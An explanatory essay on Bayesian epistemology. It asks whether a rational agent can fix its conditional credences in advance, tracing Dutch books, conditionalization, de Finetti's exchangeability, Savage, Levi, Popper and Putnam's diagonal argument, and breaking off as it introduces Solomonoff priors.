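# Can a rational agent fix all its conditional credences in advance and never revise its belief function?

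## Credences, betting odds and the question of fixing them in advance

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly a person may rationally believe one thing, given how strongly they believe other things, and how these degrees of belief, or credences, should change with new evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. A person's credences at any one time should obey the laws of probability, and when the person learns something, they should update their credences by a rule called conditionalization.

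Read strictly, these norms lead to the classical subjectivist picture of a rational agent. The agent starts with a single assignment of degrees of belief to everything it can consider. That assignment specifies what the agent should believe after each possible course of experience, so the agent learns by finding out which course has occurred and adopting the corresponding beliefs. It never needs to correct the original assignment. Philosophers and statisticians still disagree about whether a rational agent has to be like this.

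### Credences as posted prices

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 0 is certainty that something is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. Credences need some connection to behaviour, and betting traditionally provides it. In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) uses the example of a ticket that pays $10 if there was once life on Mars. Someone who thinks $1 is exactly the right price for the ticket has a credence of 0.1 that there was. Odds of m to n correspond to a credence of m/(m + n), so a credence of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.

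Suppose a bookmaker prices a ticket for every proposition about tomorrow's race. Each ticket pays $1 if its proposition turns out true and nothing otherwise, and she will buy or sell at her posted price, whichever the customer wants. If she only sold tickets, she could charge more than she thought they were worth. Her price for a proposition, in dollars, is her credence in it, and the full list of her prices at one moment is her belief function.

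Suppose she has two matters in mind: whether a certain horse wins (H) and whether the track is wet (E). Her credences are these.

| | Track wet (E) | Track dry (not-E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse wins (H) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Horse loses (not-H) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

She can choose any four inner numbers that obey the laws of probability. No credence may be below 0. A proposition that must be true gets credence 1. If two propositions exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of their credences. This last law, additivity, gives the totals P(E) = 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 and P(H) = 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45.

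The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses an example to show why an agent's prices should add up in this way. An agent has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, which sum to 1.05. She is therefore willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100 whatever happens, because exactly one ticket will pay. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, where each bet is fair by the agent's own credences but together they guarantee a loss. This one is static because the agent makes all the bets at one time.

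The general theorem is that any set of prices that breaks the laws of probability exposes the agent to a Dutch book. Hájek insists in *Dutch Book Arguments* that this theorem does not support obeying the laws without its converse, which is that prices that obey the laws admit no Dutch book. If people who obeyed the laws were just as exposed, nobody would have a reason to obey them. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, at least for a finite number of bets.

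One can object that most people are not bookmakers. A person who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a ticket priced well below her credence. A person who is a dollar short of the bus fare home may accept terrible odds for a chance of getting it. And an agent whose prices do not add up can stop trading when she sees a sharp customer coming. These are objections to treating the Dutch book as financial advice. They do less damage to the interpretation that Skyrms, in *Coherence*, attributes to Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who first put the argument forward. On that interpretation, the sharp customer is a dramatic device, and the real fault is that the agent puts two values on one thing. The pair of tickets above is $100 described another way, and she has priced it at $105. Even so, the argument assumes that two tickets held together are worth the sum of what each is worth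 alone. Hájek advises watching for that assumption wherever a Dutch book needs more than one bet, as most do.

Philosophers use "bookie" for opposite sides of a bet. At a racetrack, the bookmaker posts the odds and the public bets against them. Jeffrey explains "Dutch book" in this sense, as a set of accepted bets on which the bookmaker loses however the race turns out, and Skyrms opens with a rich bookie whose careless odds on two horses let a customer pump gold out of him. But as Hájek remarks, many philosophers use "bookie" for the clever person on the other side, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* does. From here on, the bookmaker is always the agent, who posts the odds, and the opponent is the person who bets against them, whatever word the original author used.

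### The called-off bet

The bookmaker's table also settles how likely she thinks a win is on the supposition that the track is wet. This is her conditional credence in H given E:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

For a dry track, the same division gives P(H|not-E) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30. She evidently thinks the horse runs better on a wet track. Her plain credence in a win, 0.45, is the average of her two conditional credences, weighted by her credences in a wet and a dry track.

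Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist, described a bet that measures a conditional credence. In a horse-race example, a ticket pays $1 if the track is wet and the horse wins, and nothing if the track is wet and the horse loses. If the track is dry, the bet is off and the buyer gets the price back. Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* connects this bet with de Finetti's logic, in which the statement "if E, then H" is true or false when E is true, and void when E is false.

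The called-off ticket's price, x, should equal the total price of two ordinary tickets that together give exactly the same payoffs. One pays $1 if the horse wins on a wet track, and costs $0.30. The other pays x if the track is dry, and costs 0.50x because the bookmaker's credence in a dry track is 0.50. So x = 0.30 + 0.50x, which makes x = 0.60, the same figure that the division gave. If she had posted 50 cents instead, an opponent could buy the called-off ticket from her for 50 cents and sell her the equivalent pair for 30 + 25 = 55 cents. The payoffs would cancel in every case, and she would lose 5 cents. This is de Finetti's argument as Jeffrey presents it, with the numbers from the race put in.

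Jeffrey also holds that the division formula relates the price of a conditional bet to the prices of unconditional bets, but denies that it defines the conditional price. A person can judge that a coin has an even chance of landing heads if someone tosses it, yet have no credence about whether anyone will toss it.

The called-off bet is also an imperfect measure of conditional credence. Hájek adapts a case from the philosopher Colin Howson. You may think it very unlikely that you will ever know the CIA is spying on you, given that it is, because the CIA is good at hiding it. Yet you should pay a high price for the corresponding called-off bet, because once you find out that the condition holds, you know that the CIA is spying on you and you win. The race avoids this problem because anyone can see whether the track is wet, and seeing it doesn't affect the horse's chances.

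### What conditionalization demands

The bookmaker's belief function already includes the conditional credence of 0.60 before anybody has looked at the track. Conditionalization requires that when she later learns exactly E, her new credence in H must equal her old P(H|E). To update, she sets her credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiplies the others by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. In the table, the dry column goes to zero and the wet column doubles, from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.40. The odds on a win against a loss on a wet track stay at 3 to 2. That seems reasonable, since the news that the track is wet is equally true in both remaining cases and cannot by itself favour one over the other.

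The rule amounts to two conditions, as Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, points out. Write P for the old belief function, the prior, and Q for the new one, the posterior. Provided that P(E) and Q(E) are both above zero, Q comes from P by conditionalization on E exactly when

- Q(E) = 1, and
- Q(X|E) = P(X|E) for every proposition X.

The second condition, called rigidity, is that credences conditional on E stay the same while the credence in E changes. The proof is short. If Q(E) = 1, then Q(H) = Q(H|E), which by rigidity equals P(H|E), as the rule requires. Conversely, if Q is P conditional on E, then Q(E) = P(E|E) = 1, and Q(H|E) = Q(H) = P(H|E).

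The laws of probability do not require rigidity. If the bookmaker sees the wet track and posts 0.70 on the horse and 0.30 against, her new prices obey those laws, as her old ones did, so no opponent can make a static Dutch book against either list. But her odds on a win given a wet track have moved from 3:2 to 7:3, which conditionalization forbids. The best-known attempt to show that she has gone wrong is the diachronic Dutch book, whose bets are placed at different times.

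The word "exactly" in the rule also needs care. In *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, Rescorla considers someone looking at a vase in poor light. Before looking, she gives credence 1/4 to its being blue, 1/4 to green and 1/2 to any other colour. Afterwards she is certain that it is blue or green, and her credence in green is 99/100. If she conditionalized on "blue or green", the strongest of these propositions she is certain of, she would give each colour 1/2 and lose most of what she learned by looking. Rigidity fails here because her credence in green given "blue or green" has risen from 1/2 to 99/100. Rescorla therefore restricts the rule to cases in which the new certainty about E causes the whole change in credences. He also drops the common assumption that E must be true. A bookmaker who is mistakenly certain that the track is wet still needs a credence about the horse.

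### Having the odds, planning to use them, using them

Three claims about the bookmaker are easy to confuse. The first is that her conditional credence this morning in a win given a wet track is 0.60. The second is that she plans this morning to post 0.60 if she learns that the track is wet. The third is that she posts 0.60 in the afternoon, after learning that it is wet.

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, shows with an example that an agent can have a conditional credence without being disposed to follow it. A mother is choosing a pet for her son, either a green lizard or a red salamander. Connie and Donnie have the same conditional credences, and both are practically certain that the pet is green if it is a lizard. But when they learn that it is a lizard, Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green, and Donnie that it is blue. Horowitz thinks Donnie is doing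 worse, because his reaction looks inaccurate by his own lights, but one could not detect the problem from his initial conditional credences.

A bookmaker's plan for a wet track takes effect only if she learns that the track is wet, and the fact that she learns it may be evidence of something more. Suppose that the only person who would ring her about the track is a stable hand who rings when the horse is fit. Then the call is stronger evidence that the horse will win than the rain alone, and her credence in a win given that she *learns* E might be 0.75 while P(H|E) is 0.60. Horowitz concludes from such considerations that it is bad to plan to conditionalize but good to be disposed to do so. Whether or not that is right, an argument for the plan is not by itself an argument for the conditional credence, or vice versa.

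As Skyrms points out, de Finetti's argument from called-off bets concerns only prices that a bookmaker posts at the same time, so it does not by itself justify any rule for changing them. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket on a horse for 60 cents in the morning, with the bet called off unless it rains. If it rains, she must honour that ticket in the afternoon, but the argument does not require her to keep selling tickets on the horse at 60 cents.

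Suppose she had posted only P(H) = 0.45 and P(E) = 0.50 and never considered how the weather affects the horse. The laws of probability would then allow her credence that both are true to be anywhere from 0 to 0.45, and so her conditional credence in a win on a wet track to be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. The standard version of the first Bayesian norm requires her to choose a value. A weaker version, which de Finetti and Jeffrey both favoured, requires only that she *could* choose one without changing the prices she has already posted. The difference between what the two versions require grows quickly with the number of things there are to learn. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers, but twenty have 1,048,576, and an agent who has settled in advance what to believe after every possible set of answers needs credences over all of them.

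The question has two parts. The first is whether a rational agent must have, in advance, a conditional credence for every contingency it could meet. The second is whether a rational agent that already has a conditional credence P(H|E) may ever adopt a different credence in H after learning exactly E.

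## Learning without changing the belief function: Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, 1926 to 1954

The idea of fixing a belief function at the outset grew out of a dispute about logic. In the 1920s the economist John Maynard Keynes held that exactly one probability relation connects any given premise to any given conclusion, and that a rational person who is certain of the premise believes the conclusion to the corresponding degree. On this view learning is easy to explain, because new evidence changes which relation applies to a person but not the relations themselves.

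Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, replied that he could not perceive any such relations. He suspected that nobody else could either, since people so seldom agreed about which relation held in a given case. Nobody claims to know how probable "this is red" is given "that is blue", even though both propositions are very simple. Ramsey therefore took probabilities to be a particular person's degrees of belief, and required only that they be consistent with one another. But if the link between evidence and conclusion is one person's opinion, it can change as her other opinions do, and anyone who wants it to stay fixed has to give a reason.

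De Finetti reached much the same theory without knowing of Ramsey's work. According to Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, de Finetti had a complete exposition ready by April 1928 and published in 1930. Ramsey's essay appeared in 1931, after his death at 26. De Finetti seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937.

### Ramsey on belief given a supposition

Ramsey defined a person's degree of belief in one proposition given another by means of a choice between two options. For the bookmaker at the races, with money in place of Ramsey's own measure of value, the options might be these:

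- 60 cents if the track is wet, and some fixed sum if it is dry;
- $1 if the track is wet and the horse wins, nothing if the track is wet and the horse loses, and the same fixed sum if it is dry.

If she is indifferent between them, her degree of belief in a win given a wet track is (0.60 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.60. The dry track doesn't affect the result because both options pay the same there, as in a called-off bet. Ramsey remarked that people often made such conditional bets in the eighteenth century.

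Ramsey then distinguished this number from how strongly she would believe in a win if she were certain that the track was wet. He wrote that knowledge of a fact might, for psychological reasons, "profoundly alter" a person's "whole system of beliefs". The 0.60 therefore describes the bookmaker's opinions now and may be a poor forecast of her opinions this afternoon.

Later in the essay Ramsey did give a rule for learning, now called conditionalization. After a person observes some fact, her degree of belief in anything else should "obviously" equal her earlier degree of belief in it given that fact. If her beliefs change in this way, he said, they have changed consistently. He gave almost no argument for the rule beyond calling it obvious. His Dutch book argument for the laws of probability concerns only bets on offer at one time, so it does not establish a rule that connects beliefs at two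 times. He also did not explain what someone should do when the news has already altered her whole system of beliefs.

Ramsey also thought that one could work out what initial probabilities a person's present opinions might rest on, and would find that natural selection had shaped them, with a tendency to favour simpler alternatives. But he could not see what it would mean to ask whether they were logically justified. He thought the best initial beliefs would be certainty about everything that is true.

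### De Finetti's initial opinion

In *Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources*, the lectures he published in 1937, de Finetti considered someone who predicts the next trial in a series after seeing the first n. Write Eₙ₊₁ for success on the next trial and A for the results so far. Her credence in that success is P(Eₙ₊₁) before the trials and P(Eₙ₊₁|A) after she has seen the results. De Finetti argued that P(Eₙ₊₁|A) was part of her opinion before the first trial, so experience has not refuted her first estimate and replaced it with a better one. "Nothing of this initial opinion is repudiated or corrected," he wrote. She has moved from one value of P to another, and the function itself has not changed.

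De Finetti resisted the word "corrected" because correcting an estimate means bringing it closer to a true value, and he did not believe that events have true probabilities. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, connects his outlook with the pragmatism of the Italian philosopher Giovanni Vailati and with operationalism, the doctrine that a notion is an empty word until one knows how to check statements that use it. One can check whether a coin lands heads, but there is no comparable way to check that its probability of doing so is 0.5. De Finetti concluded more from this than it supports. If there is no true value, a person who changes her conditional credences is not correcting an error, but it doesn't follow that she is making one.

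De Finetti's "initial" opinion is whatever opinion a person has when a particular inquiry starts, and it need not be one she was born with. In *Conditional Prevision and Probability*, a chapter of his later *Theory of Probability*, he insisted that every probability depends on the person's state of information at the time, as well as on her cast of mind. P(E) is shorthand for P(E|H₀), where H₀ is that state of information. He also dismissed the theory that people differ in their opinions only because they have had different experiences. Nobody could test it, since even identical twins do not have the same sensations from one instant to the next.

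### Exchangeability

The laws of probability allow many initial opinions, including some on which the past is no guide to the future. De Finetti used exchangeability to explain why sensible people nevertheless let observed frequencies influence their predictions. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, dates his work on exchangeability to 1928–1930. In her view, subjectivism became a full interpretation of probability, and a credible one to statisticians, only when *Foresight* connected exchangeability to degrees of belief.

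A person regards a series of trials as exchangeable if her credence in a sequence of results depends only on how many successes it contains, whatever their order. With three trials, she gives success-success-failure the same credence as success-failure-success and failure-success-success. In general, if each result x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

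whenever the y's are the x's in a different order. Nothing in the laws of probability requires this judgement. Someone who watches a beginner throw darts and expects her to improve should not make it.

De Finetti proved that if a person's credences are exchangeable over an endless series of trials, there is exactly one distribution F over the numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that, for every sequence of n results with s successes,

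P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s) dF(θ).

The expression θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s) is the probability of the sequence if the trials are independent and each has the same chance θ of success. The integral averages this probability over all values of θ, weighted by F. Her credences are therefore the same as those of someone who thinks that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias and spreads her credence over the possible biases according to F. De Finetti's point was that she need not believe in any such bias, though she can talk about one if she finds it convenient. She only has to judge that order makes no difference. Gillies explains that Ramsey had allowed a second, objective kind of probability for cases such as dice and radioactive atoms, and that de Finetti used exchangeability to do without it.

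The series has to be endless. Suppose someone is about to draw both balls from an urn that holds one white and one black. Her credence is 1/2 in white-black, 1/2 in black-white, and 0 in two balls of the same colour. These credences are exchangeable, but no mixture of biased coins produces them, because a coin of any bias has a probability of at least 1/2 of landing the same way on both tosses.

From the theorem one can calculate what she will predict after s successes in n trials:

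P(next succeeds | s in n) = ∫ θ^(s + 1) (1 − θ)^(n − s) dF(θ) / ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s) dF(θ).

If F is uniform, so that equal ranges of bias get equal weight, the integral in the denominator is s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)! and the whole fraction reduces to (s + 1)/(n + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. The rule gives 1/2 before any trials and 11/12 after ten successes in ten trials. The 11/12 is her credence in eleven straight successes, 1/12, divided by her credence in ten, 1/11. She had both credences before the first trial, so she had their ratio too. She would already have paid about 92 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the eleventh trial succeeded, with the bet called off unless the first ten all succeeded.

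If F had put all its weight on θ = 1/2, her credences would still have been exchangeable, but her credence in the next success would have stayed at 1/2 however many successes she saw. How much she learns from experience therefore depends on the F she started with. There are also patterns that no agent with an exchangeable belief function can learn.

### Counting the contingencies

Exchangeability also reduces the number of credences the agent must choose at the start. Suppose she will observe twenty trials. For each trial, she needs a credence in success given each possible sequence of earlier results. That means one credence for the first trial, two for the second, four for the third, and 524,288 for the twentieth, or 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 in total. The laws of probability leave her free to choose every one of them. If order makes no difference, she only has to divide her credence among the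 21 possible totals, from no successes to twenty. These credences must sum to 1, so choosing twenty of them fixes the last one and all her conditional credences.

The uniform F gives each total a credence of 1/21, so twenty successes in a row get 1/21. Any particular sequence with ten successes gets 1 in 3,879,876, because 184,756 such sequences share the same 1/21. If she had instead given all 1,048,576 sequences equal credence, her credences would be the same as for the coin whose bias is certainly 1/2, and she would learn nothing about later trials from earlier ones.

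The philosopher Rudolf Carnap looked to logic to settle this choice of starting point in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He rejected equal credence for every complete description of the individuals because it makes learning from experience impossible. He preferred equal credence for every distribution of totals, which in the present case gives (s + 1)/(n + 2). In later work he described a rational person as starting with a credence function prior to all experience and getting her credences at any later time by conditionalizing it on everything she has observed. The structure is de Finetti's, but Carnap wanted logic to constrain the function that de Finetti left to the individual. Levi, in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, reports that Carnap and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys hoped to single out one correct function by adding principles such as symmetry. Levi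 agrees with Ramsey and Savage, who doubted that this could work.

### Savage's two proverbs

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, extended the demand from beliefs to decisions. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a person chooses among acts, and each act has a consequence in every possible state of the world. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

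Savage also treated a series of decisions as one decision. A person who expects to learn more and choose again can choose now among complete policies, each of which specifies what she will do in every possible case. He summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Carried to its extreme, looking before leaping means surveying every possible policy for the rest of her life, in the smallest detail, and choosing one now. After that, she only has to find out which case has arisen and do what the policy specifies, just as de Finetti's predictor only has to find the right value of P.

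Savage called this extreme utterly ridiculous. He objected that the task is beyond human power, not that the person might come to regret her policy. People cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess in this way. The example of the twenty trials supports his objection. Even if the observer only bets on success or failure before each trial, her policy must include a bet for each of the 1,048,575 records she might have seen by then. There are 2^1,048,575 possible policies, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

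Savage nevertheless built his theory on "Look before you leap". He argued that when people cross a bridge when they come to it, they confine their attention to a problem small enough that they can look before they leap. He called such a problem a small world, and contrasted it with the grand world, which leaves nothing out. A small world ignores some distinctions, so that "the sixth egg is rotten" covers countless states of the grand world that differ in the weather or the health of the cook. Its consequences are also provisional, because how much good a six-egg omelette does anyone depends on who turns up for breakfast.

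Savage admitted he could not say how to choose a small world, and suspected it was a matter of judgement and experience. He also found that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield probabilities that disagree with those of the grand world. He thought there was little danger of being misled by such a world, but he had no practical test to rule it out.

These admissions limit how far his theory supports a permanent belief function. Within one small world, a person can fix her conditional credences and keep them. If she then notices a distinction that her small world neglected, she needs a belief function for a larger world. A grand-world function would guarantee that the old and new functions agreed, but she would have to carry out the impossible survey to get it.

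### The assumption about time

Levi argues that Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all relied on an unstated rule for change over time. He treats a person's credences as determined by her state of full belief, which comprises everything she is certain of, and her confirmational commitment. This commitment is a function that specifies her credences for each state of full belief she might be in. The bookmaker's commitment assigns 0.45 to a win when she has no news of the track, and 0.60 when the only news is that it is wet. Her credence in a win may therefore change because she has learned something about the track or because she has changed her commitment.

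This lets Levi distinguish two principles that are easily confused. Confirmational conditionalization applies within a single commitment and requires that the credences for a larger body of information equal those for the smaller body, conditional on the added information. Temporal conditionalization is the ordinary rule of updating, which relates a person's credences at two times. A person who satisfies the confirmational principle will satisfy the temporal one only if she keeps the same commitment throughout. Levi observes that when Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage estimated an unknown quantity, they moved from prior to posterior by Bayes's theorem, and so assumed that the commitment had stayed the same. Ian Hacking named this assumption in 1967.

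De Finetti fits Levi's reading less well than the others do, because he explicitly said that the function P is not modified. He had no argument, though, that it must not be modified.

The called-off bet does not supply one. Its use as a measure of conditional credence depends on Savage's sure-thing principle, by which the size of a payoff should not affect the choice between two options that both pay it in some state. The bookmaker can therefore ignore the refund on a dry track. But a dry track is possible when the bet is offered and no longer possible once she has seen the rain. Levi points out that a further step is needed to conclude that she should then value the options as she did before. He accepts that step for a person whose commitment is unchanged.

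Levi then uses the subjectivists' own admission that logic does not dictate any particular commitment against them. A person who started with a uniform F chose it from many permissible functions, so she ought to be able to regret the choice and revise it for good reasons. But if she must have exact credences at every moment, Levi sees no way for her to move from one commitment to another without begging the question. He would let her suspend judgement and treat several belief functions as permissible while she considers the matter, much as she might stop believing a disputed claim to investigate it.

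De Finetti could answer that if the results of the trials are her reason for giving up the uniform F, then P conditional on those results already takes that reason into account. On Levi's view, this answer also begs the question, because it uses the disputed function to decide how much the results should count.

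## What a fixed belief function can fail to learn, 1957 to 1967

De Finetti's predictor has settled in advance how she will respond to any results, but her response may be poor. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, in strict alternation for 50 tosses. Most people would expect heads next. But if an agent regards the tosses as exchangeable and starts with the uniform F, her credence in heads after 25 heads in 50 tosses is 26/52, or 1/2. It will still be 1/2 after a thousand more tosses in the same pattern.

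Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, compares twenty alternating tosses with an irregular series, THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which also contains ten heads. An agent with exchangeable credences must have the same credence in heads on the next toss after either series. Schwarz thinks heads is likelier after the first, and concludes that a rational agent's initial credences should not be exchangeable. They should be a mixture that gives some credence to simple patterns and the rest to chance processes.

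A very small share for the pattern is enough. Suppose the agent had given one millionth of her initial credence to strict alternation starting with heads, and had spread the rest as before. Her exchangeable part divides 1/51 equally among all the sequences of 50 tosses with 25 heads, so the sequence she saw gets

1 / (51 × C(50,25)),

where C(50,25), the number of such sequences, is about 126 trillion. That is about 1 in 6.4 quadrillion. If the coin strictly alternates, the same sequence has probability 1. Conditionalization therefore turns odds of a million to one against alternation into odds of about 6 billion to 1 in favour. Alternation takes the lead at the nineteenth toss.

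This agent learns the pattern without changing her belief function, so the alternating coin does not refute de Finetti. But she learns it only because she gave alternation positive credence beforehand. If a hypothesis H has credence 0, then P(H|E) is also 0 for every E with positive credence, so learning E cannot raise H's credence. An exchangeable agent has this problem with nearly every pattern. Whatever her F, she gives credence 0 to each particular infinite sequence that contains both a head and a tail.

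According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti did not regard exchangeability as a postulate of rationality, and he studied weaker symmetry judgements, which he called partial exchangeability. In one weaker form, the agent keeps separate counts of what follows a head and what follows a tail. In the 50 alternating tosses, a head followed a tail 24 times out of 24, so with a uniform prior for each count her credence in heads is now 25/26. But she does no better than chance on a coin that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, because heads and tails follow each outcome equally often. She could let her credences depend on more than one previous toss, but she would have to build this in before the tosses began.

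### Red or Blue

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper used a game called Red or Blue to attack the rule that, after many trials, the observed frequency is the best estimate of a probability. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) describes a gambler who plays heads or tails on credit, winning or losing a shilling on each toss. The result for each toss is Red if he owes the bank money after it, and Blue otherwise. The players of Red or Blue bet on these colours.

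The situation is almost symmetrical between debt and credit, so Popper gives each colour a probability of about 1/2. But the observed frequencies are unlikely to be close to equal. A gambler who is 50 shillings in debt cannot produce a Blue for at least 50 tosses, so the colours come in long runs. Popper takes figures from William Feller's probability textbook for a coin tossed every second for a year. The probability is about 0.9 that one colour leads the other by more than two months in total, and more than 0.5 that it leads by more than eight months, which means it takes up over five sixths of the year.

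Suppose Red has come up 100,000 times and Blue 10 times. An exchangeable agent with the uniform F will offer odds of about 9,000 to 1 on Red, whichever colour came last. This is a terrible mistake if the last colour was Blue, because the gambler's balance must then be zero or more. If the balance is zero, Red and Blue are equally likely to come next, and if it is above zero, the next colour must be Blue. Someone who knows the rules would therefore bet on Blue at even odds.

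De Finetti could answer that someone who knows the rules would not judge the colours exchangeable. Gillies therefore considers an observer who sees only the colours and does not know what produces them. If she starts by judging them exchangeable, she will keep that judgement as she conditionalizes, however badly her predictions turn out. Gillies argues that exchangeability is a safe assumption only when trials are objectively independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the chances in another. If so, exchangeability cannot replace objective probability in the way de Finetti hoped, because one needs the objective notion to know when to assume exchangeability. In *Bayesianism and the Fixity of the Theoretical Framework*, Gillies (2001) concludes more broadly that conditionalization is suitable only while the theoretical framework of an inquiry stays fixed.

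The colours alone do contain a clue, because Red can replace Blue only on an odd-numbered toss and Blue can replace Red only on an even-numbered one. The gambler's balance is odd after an odd number of tosses and even after an even number. Red replaces Blue only when the balance falls from 0 to −1, and Blue replaces Red only when it rises back to 0. An observer who noticed this pattern would have an excellent reason to give up exchangeability. But her exchangeable credences depend only on how often each colour has appeared, so the pattern cannot affect them while her belief function stays fixed.

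Popper thought that evidence of this kind bears on which experiment one is observing. If a die shows too many sixes, an investigator may look inside it and find a piece of lead. He then replaces the hypothesis that the die is homogeneous with the hypothesis that it is loaded. A subjectivist can describe this as ordinary conditionalization if the investigator already had some credence in a loaded die, which is plausible because loaded dice are familiar. It is much less plausible that someone watching a series of colours would already have some credence in a hidden running total.

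Popper admitted that the frequency rule can succeed without independence. It gives the right frequency for the series 01010101…, and if one treats each "01" as a single symbol, the series never varies. Similarly, an agent who had grouped the alternating coin's tosses into pairs would have seen heads-tails 25 times out of 25. If she judged the pairs exchangeable and had a uniform prior over the four kinds of pair, her credence that the next pair will be heads-tails would be 26/29. Her success depends on how she divides the series, which the axioms of probability do not determine.

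### How much a prior can commit one to

The agent may also rule out possibilities without realizing it. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher who criticized the subjective theory, gave an example in 1978. Suppose an agent is about to draw a long series of balls and judges the draws exchangeable. Her credence that the first ball will be purple is 0.001. If it is purple, her credence that the second will be too is at most 0.002. These look like the modest opinions of someone who knows little about the balls and does not expect many purple ones.

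Write θ for the proportion of purple balls in the long run. By de Finetti's theorem, the agent's two opinions limit how uncertain she can be about θ:

- the average value of θ is her credence that the first ball is purple, 0.001;
- the average value of θ² is her credence that the first two are both purple, at most 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002;
- the variance of θ, which measures its spread, is the second average minus the square of the first, at most 0.000002 − 0.000001 = 0.000001.

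By Chebyshev's inequality, a general theorem of probability, the probability that θ lies at least d from its average is at most the variance divided by d². For d = 0.01 this gives 0.000001/0.0001 = 0.01. So before drawing any balls, the agent must be at least 99% sure that the long-run proportion of purple balls is within 0.01 of 0.001. Her credence that the proportion is 10% or higher must also be no more than about 1 in 9,800.

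She might reply that she should have given a higher credence to a second purple ball after a first. If she raises that number from 0.002 to 0.1, the upper bound on her credence that θ is at least 0.01 from its average rises from 0.01 to 0.99, which hardly constrains that credence. Exchangeable credences therefore need not be dogmatic. But she has changed a conditional credence by working out what her opinions implied, without observing anything. She was not entitled to do that if her first belief function was supposed to be permanent.

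### Putnam's diagonal argument

In these examples, the agent could have avoided the trouble by starting with a better prior. In *'Degree of Confirmation' and Inductive Logic* (1963), a critique of Carnap's inductive logic, Hilary Putnam asked whether any prior could be good enough for every case. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam believed that Carnap's aim was to design a universal learning machine, and set out to prove that no such machine is possible.

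Putnam proposed two conditions for a fixed belief function. First, it should eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning every one that a computer program could generate with unlimited time and memory. Second, it should be computable, so that a program can work out its credence in the next outcome from any record of earlier ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no belief function can meet both conditions. The proof starts with any computable belief function for an endless series of tosses and constructs a sequence as follows.

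1. Compute the agent's credence in heads on the first toss. If it is 1/2 or less, make the first outcome heads. If it is more than 1/2, make it tails.
2. Compute her credence in heads on the second toss, given the first outcome, and choose the second outcome by the same rule.
3. Continue in this way for every later toss, each time using the whole record so far.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the agent's credence in the outcome that comes next is never above 1/2, so she never detects the pattern.

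If the agent has the uniform exchangeable prior, her credence in heads on the first toss is 1/2, so Putnam's construction makes the first outcome heads. Her credence in heads then rises to 2/3, so the second outcome is tails. It goes back to 1/2, which gives heads, and then to 3/5, which gives tails. Continuing this way produces the alternating coin. If she has already reserved a millionth of her credence for that pattern, her credence in heads on the first toss is slightly above 1/2, so the construction starts with tails and produces tails, heads, followed by heads, tails, heads, tails for ever. She can reserve credence for this sequence too, but her new function is also computable, so another sequence will defeat it.

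For every n, the agent's credence in the first n outcomes of the sequence she fails to learn is at most 1/2ⁿ. Her credence in the whole infinite sequence is therefore 0, which means she is certain beforehand that it will not occur.

Putnam's argument applies equally to an agent who revises her belief function by a computable rule, so being ready to revise is not enough to escape it. Suppose that for every possible record of outcomes, the rule determines her credence in heads after all her revisions. Multiplying these credences together along each sequence gives a single belief function, and conditionalizing with that function produces exactly the same predictions. The function is computable, so some computable sequence defeats it. She can escape the argument only if her predictions depend on something besides the record of outcomes and a computable rule.

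Putnam proposed that scientists consider hypotheses as people put them forward, test them against one another, and keep an accepted hypothesis until observation refutes it. If somebody proposes the right hypothesis, scientists who follow this method will eventually accept it and then have no reason to give it up. Their predictions depend partly on which hypotheses people have thought of, so two groups with the same data may make different predictions, and nobody could have written these predictions down in advance as a function of the data alone.

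Putnam's method guarantees nothing unless someone proposes the right hypothesis. Having a program generate the proposals from the data would not help, because the whole method would then be computable and Putnam's construction would apply to it. The method also does not specify how much credence a new hypothesis should receive or where that credence should come from.

### Priors that list every computable pattern

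Another response is to put every computable pattern on the list at the start. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematical theory of induction, proposed several priors of this kind. The simplest is a weighted average of all the computable probability functions μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, including those that describe chance processes:

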